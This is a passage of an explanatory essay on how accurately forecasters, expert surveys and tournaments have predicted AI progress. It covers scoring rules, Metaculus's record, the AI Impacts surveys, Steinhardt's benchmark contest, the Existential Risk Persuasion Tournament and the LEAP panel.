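The baseline score compares a forecast with one that spreads probability evenly, which Metaculus says is pretty easy to beat. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecast of 100% scores 100 if it is right. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. On the gold medal, forecasts of 8.6% and 2.3% would have scored −254 and −444.

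The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. If the superforecasters and the experts had been the only two entrants, the experts would have scored +132 and the superforecasters −132. Comparing forecasters on the same question corrects for its difficulty, but it can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. The experts would have scored well even though they gave less than a 10% chance to something that happened.

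Forecasts of a quantity such as a benchmark score can be compared with tougher references than an even spread, including "no change", which repeats the latest value, and a trend line. Suppose the best AI scores 40% on a benchmark in January and has been gaining two points a month. For the following January, "no change" gives 40% and the trend line gives 64%. If a forecaster predicts 60% and the actual score is 70%, the forecaster's error is 10 points, which is two thirds smaller than the 30-point error of "no change" but larger than the trend line's 6-point error.

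In the survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suspects this was partly because respondents didn't extend the existing trend and instead reasoned that the benchmark was meant to be hard. Extending a trend can also produce errors, because a rising straight line will eventually predict a score above 100%, which no system can reach.

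### Many questions, one cause

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains why it makes sense to add logarithmic scores. If the events are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to all the outcomes together. Two forecasters' totals can then be compared in the same way as the 1.5 to 1 above.

Forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent. If progress speeds up, scores in coding and mathematics rise together, and company revenues may follow. A forecaster who expected fast progress will therefore get twenty questions right or wrong for the same reason.

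By a standard formula, if the results of *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With a correlation of just 0.1, 64 questions carry about as much information as 9 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 10. The eight missed deadlines that seemed decisive at 20 to 1 would count as fewer than three independent misses if their correlation were 0.3.

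In 2024, Metaculus began to allow for this with question weights. Each of *N* logically related questions gets a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so a group of three counts as 1.5 questions and a group of 64 as about 6. Metaculus admits that many weights depend on judgment. In a contest between forecasting bots, weighting moved one bot from 18th place to 36th, even though it had forecast more than 100 questions.

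Even after weighting, a small lead is weak evidence of greater skill. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 peer points per question. If the two teams were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would turn up about 94% of the time.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported that the site's community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, had an average Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 across all subjects (lower is better). The post called the AI performance close to random, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster who knew only that 36.5% of such events happen, and always gave that probability, would have scored slightly better than the community, at 0.232.

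The "Metaculus prediction", a second forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored better, with 0.168 on AI questions and 0.120 overall. The community's forecasts on AI questions scored worse a year before resolution (0.254) than at resolution (0.198), though only 13 questions had been open for at least a year.

Metaculus (2023) answered in May with an analysis of all 152 resolved AI questions. Its researchers averaged each score over the time the question was open and rescaled numerical ranges to make the CRPS roughly comparable with the Brier score.

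| | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 dates and quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Community forecast | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Even forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The researchers objected to calling 0.207 "near chance" because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a worse score on any event with a probability between 30% and 70%. They also ran a simulation in which each question resolved at random with the probability the community had given it. This made the community perfectly calibrated, but it still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

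This is a good defense of the crowd's calibration but a weaker one of its usefulness, because forecasters who stay near 50% on questions they can't answer may be perfectly calibrated yet provide little information. The result for dates and quantities is more impressive, since the community's error was 44% lower than that of an even forecast. Metaculus found less than a 0.1% chance that luck explained this, but its method resampled the questions as if they were independent, so the true figure is probably higher. Metaculus was also evaluating its own site against an easy baseline, and a commenter pointed out the conflict of interest.

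Pushing forecasts away from 50% helped on the yes-or-no questions and hurt slightly on the others. According to the researchers, the community was already overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, and the adjustment increased that overconfidence.

In the July 2021 data, forecasters expected too much on yes-or-no questions but did not lean either way on numerical ones. The 41 resolved yes-or-no questions were about whether some AI development would happen by a certain date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. Of the 16 numerical questions, eight showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower progress, but only two results fell in the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have been. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found a tendency to overestimate in Metaculus forecasts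 on all subjects, so the shortfall on yes-or-no questions may reflect a general habit of expecting things to happen rather than particular optimism about AI.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, from July 2023, is the most detailed study of whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate progress. It covers 69 resolved questions out of 111, all requiring a date or quantity, and the tournament awarded prize money for good forecasts. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures were also slightly too high, though chance could explain that. Some of the measures had little to do with AI. The computing questions, for example, used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

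The average logarithmic score in that tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A forecast that spreads probability evenly across the possible outcomes scores zero, and about 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat that. In the forum discussion of the study, a Metaculus researcher raised two objections. The first was that comparing scores at closing time was unfair to the AI forecasts, because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. The second was that 70% is better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecast doesn't always beat an evenly spread one. When forecasting the total of two dice, it does so only two times in three, because unlikely totals sometimes come up.

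Nobody seems to have published a newer study of Metaculus's AI questions as a group. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.084 for the Metaculus community on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions of all kinds, which confirms that the crowd forecasts well in general but doesn't show how well it forecasts AI. There is some evidence on AI benchmarks from an experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated groups in the experiment, while superforecasters on another platform underestimated progress by the widest margin.

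The 2025 survey didn't use Metaculus forecasts, but its results suggest that the direction of error can change. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey's combined forecast as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Raising the benchmark forecasts and lowering the economic ones to correct for the 2023 findings would have made the revenue forecast worse.

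## How AI researchers' published dates have held up

AI researchers know the subject better than most people, so journalists and officials often ask them when AI milestones will arrive. An early review seemed to show that their predicted dates were no different from anyone else's.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published that review, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, in 2012. They started with 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and collected by the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range and used any date given with 50% confidence. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgment because they can describe either a range or a deadline.

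More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The paper also compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and found the two groups indistinguishable.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their published spreadsheet had a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a forecaster had reached a date, but no column for expertise. Exactly 62 predictions carried the "expert authority" label. An expert who relied on intuition would get it, and so would an amateur who quoted experts, but an expert who built a model would not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people working specifically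 on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

The clustering result still holds, because it doesn't depend on that column. But it is only weak evidence that researchers always think AI is 20 years away, since someone who expects AI in 100 years has less reason to publish a date. Even if a correct comparison had found that amateurs and experts give the same dates, it would not have shown that experts know nothing, because amateurs may get their dates from reading experts.

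### From three answers to a curve

Surveying everyone in a field can avoid some of this selection. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

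The survey team invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 it recruited from two conferences, and 738 people took part in 2022. In 2023 it recruited from six publication venues and got 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 responses came from 15% of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, each of whom could claim $50 for answering.

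A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, distrusts its 15% response rate and suspects that researchers who don't worry about AI never opened the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. The bias the researchers could measure in the dates went the other way. People who had done their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond and expected human-level AI sooner than the others did, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

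Each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. The researchers then fit these three points with a gamma distribution, a smooth, lopsided curve that starts at the survey date and has two adjustable numbers, for shape and scale. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve can't always match all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

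Poor fits like this matter little because they mostly cancel out when the researchers combine the curves by averaging every respondent's probability for each year. Newspapers report the year in which this average passes 50%.

Averaging works badly when people disagree as much as these researchers do. Suppose half of them are sure that a milestone will come before 2040, and the other half are sure it will come after 2150. The average stays at 50% for the 110 years in between, and one person changing sides could move the reported date by a century. The real answers are less extreme, but Adamczewski found that when researchers were asked about the automation of all occupations, one large group gave probabilities near zero for 2100 and another gave probabilities near 100%. The averaged curve for that question reaches 50% by about 2110 and 80% only by 2843.

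The obvious alternative is to take the median probability for each year. This gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski prefers this method but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

### The same question, decades apart

In the 2023 survey, the forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, though the two have almost the same definition. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor means that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so HLMI should bring full or nearly full automation with it. The gap between the two dates was 69 years in 2023, 104 in 2022 and 75 in 2016.

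Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labor comes later than HLMI because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that respondents to the full automation question first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. Considering specific jobs may well have made them think harder about what "all occupations" includes. If so, the later date might be the more considered one, though newspapers have mostly reported the earlier.

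A second wording effect comes from the form of the question. Half the respondents name the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability, and the other half give the probability that it is reached by a given year. Adamczewski reports these median raw answers from 2023.

| Question | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
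| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

Respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years or within 40, depending on which form of the question they saw. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues got 17 and 34 years. The forms were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had the same opinions on average. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

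Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years to human level, compared with the same survey's headline results of 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for full automation of labor.

Adamczewski would merge the forecasts for HLMI and full automation into one, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would quote at least two of those points instead of a single year. Individual answers vary even more, with the middle half of the experts putting the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

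### Thirteen years in one year

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

Researchers really did change their minds in the year that brought ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey drew on four more venues than the previous one, but respondents from the new venues gave answers similar to those from the old ones, so the change did not come from who took part. Wording can't explain it either, since both surveys used the same mix of question wordings. Grace and colleagues tested the answers of respondents who named years, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for either shift.

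Relative to the time remaining, the median forecasts for HLMI and full automation moved by about the same amount, although the first moved 13 years earlier and the second 48. The wait for HLMI shrank by 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation shrank by 35%, from 142 years to 93. The shift for full automation looks dramatic because the average curve rises so slowly. Between its 20% and 50% points, the 2023 curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year, so if everyone became ten points more confident, the median would move by roughly 20 years. The same change would move the HLMI median by about five years.

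The changes in the full-automation forecast since 2016 are harder to defend than a revision after surprising news. The median was 2136 in 2016. By 2022 it had moved 28 years later, to 2164, although language models had gone from a minor research topic to GPT-3 in the meantime, and a year later it moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The median for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. *2022 AI expert survey results*, an early announcement that put the second date at 2059, calls this "about eight years shorter". The time remaining did fall from 45 years to 37, but mostly because six years had passed.

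The predicted date for AI did not recede by a year every year, as it would have if researchers always thought AI was 20 years away, which the old clustering suggested. But their predictions stayed the same for six years and then shifted by thirteen, so they don't seem to rest on any detailed model of how AI will develop. The surveys are good evidence of which way opinion in the field is moving, but not of the decade in which machines will do everything. Grace would probably not object, since AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

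The dates for narrower tasks, which are the ones that someone can check, changed less. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys and found that the median dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked forecasts for 32 narrow tasks from the first survey, including transcribing speech, writing a top-forty song and playing Atari games. Respondents had estimated when each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore was writing six and a half years after the survey, so he subtracted a year to allow for that development time and looked at what the experts had expected to be feasible within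 five and a half years.

The median answers gave four tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved by then, 20 tasks between 10% and 49%, seven tasks between 50% and 89%, and one task more than 90%. Levermore estimated each probability by eye and calculated that the experts expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be achieved. He judged that 10 had been, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

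The experts' average Brier score was 0.19 (lower is better). Levermore then asked what they would have scored if all their predictions had been more optimistic, or all less optimistic.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.19 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 |
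| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

(His summary swaps the 0.26 and the 0.27, which makes no practical difference.)

Levermore concludes that the experts did "a fairly good job", but their score of 0.19 is only slightly better than a simple alternative. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. Nobody knew in 2016 how many would happen, so getting the overall pace right was an achievement. The small difference suggests that the experts were less good at predicting which tasks would come first, although the shuffled dates scored much worse, at least in the single random draw that Levermore tried.

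Errors in opposite directions also cancelled out in the total. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. An expert who was too pessimistic about language and too optimistic about robots could expect nine milestones to be met, close to the actual ten, and still be badly wrong about which abilities AI would gain.

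Some of the precision comes from Levermore's method, which rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had given instead of fitting curves. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten therefore counted as 10%. He thinks this treats the experts unfairly. It also makes the comparison with longer waits less informative. If a task had a 50% chance at five years, stretching the wait by 1.2 moves that chance to six years, which is past the cut-off, so the forecast drops at once from 50% to 10%. Such jumps may explain why a delay of only a fifth raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25.

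Levermore also made all the judgments alone and calls them somewhat subjective. A second judge who didn't know the forecasts would have made the work considerably stronger. He counted only what laboratories had shown in public, though the question was about what they *could* do, so his count of 10 is probably too low. He published his justifications in a separate appendix, so readers can dispute particular verdicts. He describes the work as a quickly produced blog post.

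Levermore also scored only the half of the experts who had named years, because the others had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead and none of those dates had arrived. The two groups' answers again show the wording effect. Experts who named a year gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty hit within 10 years, but those who gave a probability for 10 years said 27.5%. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that forecasts were later for five tasks when people gave probabilities, the same for three and earlier for two. The first ten-year deadlines passed in 2026, so somebody could now score the other half too.

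Levermore warned that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty. The researchers' predictions failed the next large test, which was in mathematics.

### The Millennium problem

More than 1,000 researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024. They estimated when AI would be able to do various tasks, including solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median date for that task was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

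AI Impacts issued the results in September 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as subject experts, and by December AI-assisted work had solved several Millennium Prize problems.

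The milestone therefore arrived 28 years before the median date and 21 months after the survey. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it in less than a year. OpenAI did this one in September 2026, so it had become feasible by late 2025 at the latest. The unclaimed prize doesn't affect this result, because the question was only about solving a problem.

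A median of 2054 can still leave some chance of 2026, and a single question can go wrong for reasons specific to it. But this one had looked distant for some time. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. The exceptions included solving a Millennium problem and proving publishable theorems. Researchers weren't alone in missing it. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and had just argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance that AI will solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

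Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, and many of the surveyed researchers may have assumed the same. That would explain why they were roughly right about transcription and translation, which were already improving steadily when they answered, but wrong by decades about original mathematics, where AI had almost no track record to extrapolate from.

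### Other milestones, early and late

The 2016 survey gave dates for several other tasks that are now possible to compare with events. Its best-known results come from a 2018 paper by Grace and others, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Milestone | Date for an even chance (2016 survey) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | About three years early |
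| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US university mathematics contest | About 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Late |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Open |

The essay date was off by a fairly ordinary amount. GPT-4 was already getting A's on Bryan Caplan's university economics exams in 2023, so it could easily have written a school history essay. The Putnam date was off by much more. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student got 90. DeepSeek ran the test itself, after the contest, but 2050 would be far too late even if the model had needed another year or two.

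The experts expected AI to fold laundry sooner than it could write a school essay, but in 2022 robots could fold clothes only slowly and with frequent mistakes. This fits Levermore's finding about robotics. Researchers seem to have underestimated what AI would do with words and symbols and overestimated what it would do with physical objects.

Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 group for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but earlier dates for their own occupation, AI research.

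The 2023 respondents also gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. Some of that shift is an artefact, because the survey kept every old task, including any that AI could already do, and the fitted curves start on the day of the survey, so the median can't fall in the past. If everyone in 2016 had said 2022 and everyone in 2023 had said "already", the published date would still have moved later.

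The 2023 survey's near-term forecasts look too slow so far. The abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists three tasks that AI had at least an even chance of doing by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, imitating a popular musician's new song so well that listeners can't tell, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. The last has almost certainly happened. Todd notes that by April 2026 the best AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability, and fine-tuning a small open model takes a skilled person less time than that. AI can probably build the website too, but a judge would have to decide how secure the site must be to count.

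## How forecasting tournaments and expert panels have done

Forecasters in tournaments have mostly made the same mistake about AI as the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, expecting too little progress. Tournaments reward accuracy, and many of the people who enter them have good records on other subjects, whereas AI Impacts paid researchers for answering its survey regardless of accuracy. This suggests that researchers' dates were not poor only because they had little practice at forecasting and no reason to try hard.

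### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In an early test in August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best score that any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The group had built one of the benchmarks, MATH, from school mathematics contest problems. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exams. The other two tested whether AI could recognize actions in videos and whether it could classify images altered to fool it.

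*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions, so the forecasts were much too confident as well as too low. AI improved somewhat faster than forecasters expected on videos and somewhat more slowly on the altered images.

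The MATH result depended heavily on the exact deadline. Google announced the score of 50.3% on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had resolved a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But their forecasts would still have proved too low a year later. They had predicted a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, and AI nearly reached that score three years early.

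Hypermind's interface may have made the forecasts worse, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. To check this, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the score AI actually reached in 2022.

One commenter suggested, admittedly in hindsight, that the forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores on other benchmarks rose after their release. The best score on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A low score on a new benchmark may mean the benchmark is hard, or only that few people have tried it. This is a good argument for a wide distribution, though it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to expect 50% specifically.

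Steinhardt suspected that machine learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had no recorded forecasts to confirm this, so he entered his own in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score had risen to 69.6% by the next deadline, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. GPT-4 set the MMLU record with 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but missed badly again on MMLU. Steinhardt had publicly warned them that their median of 72.5% looked too low, since combining two existing methods should already have given about 74%.

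Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts in another tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He based this ranking on only two benchmarks. The other tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so he had no results to check its forecasts against and compared them with Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024 instead. This was a reasonable stopgap, because Metaculus had an extra year of information, but it counted anyone who disagreed with Metaculus as wrong. Later results support his view that the experts did better than the superforecasters.

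### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages in which participants had an incentive to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts.

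By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
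| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every one of these outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the logarithmic scores would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. With a correlation of 0.3, four questions carry about as much information as two, and the ratio drops to roughly 9 to 1. That still clearly favors the experts, but the outcomes surprised them too. On average, they gave these outcomes only about a one in four chance.

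Across all subjects combined, the experts had no such lead. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters about AI partly because experts tend to expect a lot from the technology they study. If AI had stalled, the same tendency would have made them less accurate. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their climate forecasts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million.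 The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual participants did not beat the "no change" formula or a trend line. The "no change" formula would have done very badly on MATH scores, but the institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

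Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" formula, but it didn't beat the trend line. People forecasting something that changes steadily could therefore extend the trend line instead of paying for a tournament.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

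| Question | Value given with the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
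| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look almost perfect partly because of luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the reported record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the accurate overall figure combines two less accurate ones. The starting figure of 24% also came from OpenAI, but the forecasts were scored using Epoch's tests, in which o3's best score was nearer 19%. On RE-Bench, the result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch thinks other leading models might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too low.

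When Epoch first published its analysis, it listed the OSWorld result as 66.3%. It later corrected this to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' measured error from about 6 percentage points to nearly 13.

On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because an AI that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. A similar belief may have affected answers to the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much AI could help people with little training. They did better on the ratings for cybersecurity and for AI acting on its own, putting the chances of an increase at 60% and 65%. Both ratings rose.

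The largest miss was revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent predicted growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest was a real forecasting mistake, as revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, faster than even a crowd of AI enthusiasts expected.

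Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, compared with 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average across the five benchmarks was about 81%, almost exactly the intended 80%. But fewer than half of the respondents to each question gave a valid range, and those who did may well have been more careful than the rest.

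### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked the same people new questions almost every month since June 2025 and repeats some of the old ones, whereas most surveys and tournaments ask their questions once. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, lists 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

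Most of its questions are still open, but AI has already reached or nearly reached several of the forecasts.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems, in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
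| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% | OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof in September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was the most clearly wrong. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed 90% more than four years early. The public's median forecast was 50%, which AI passed even sooner.

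The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of programming problems, which equaled the median expert's forecast for 2030. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the score makes AI's improvement look more sudden than it was.

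On the time-horizon question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result passed the public's median and nearly matched the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

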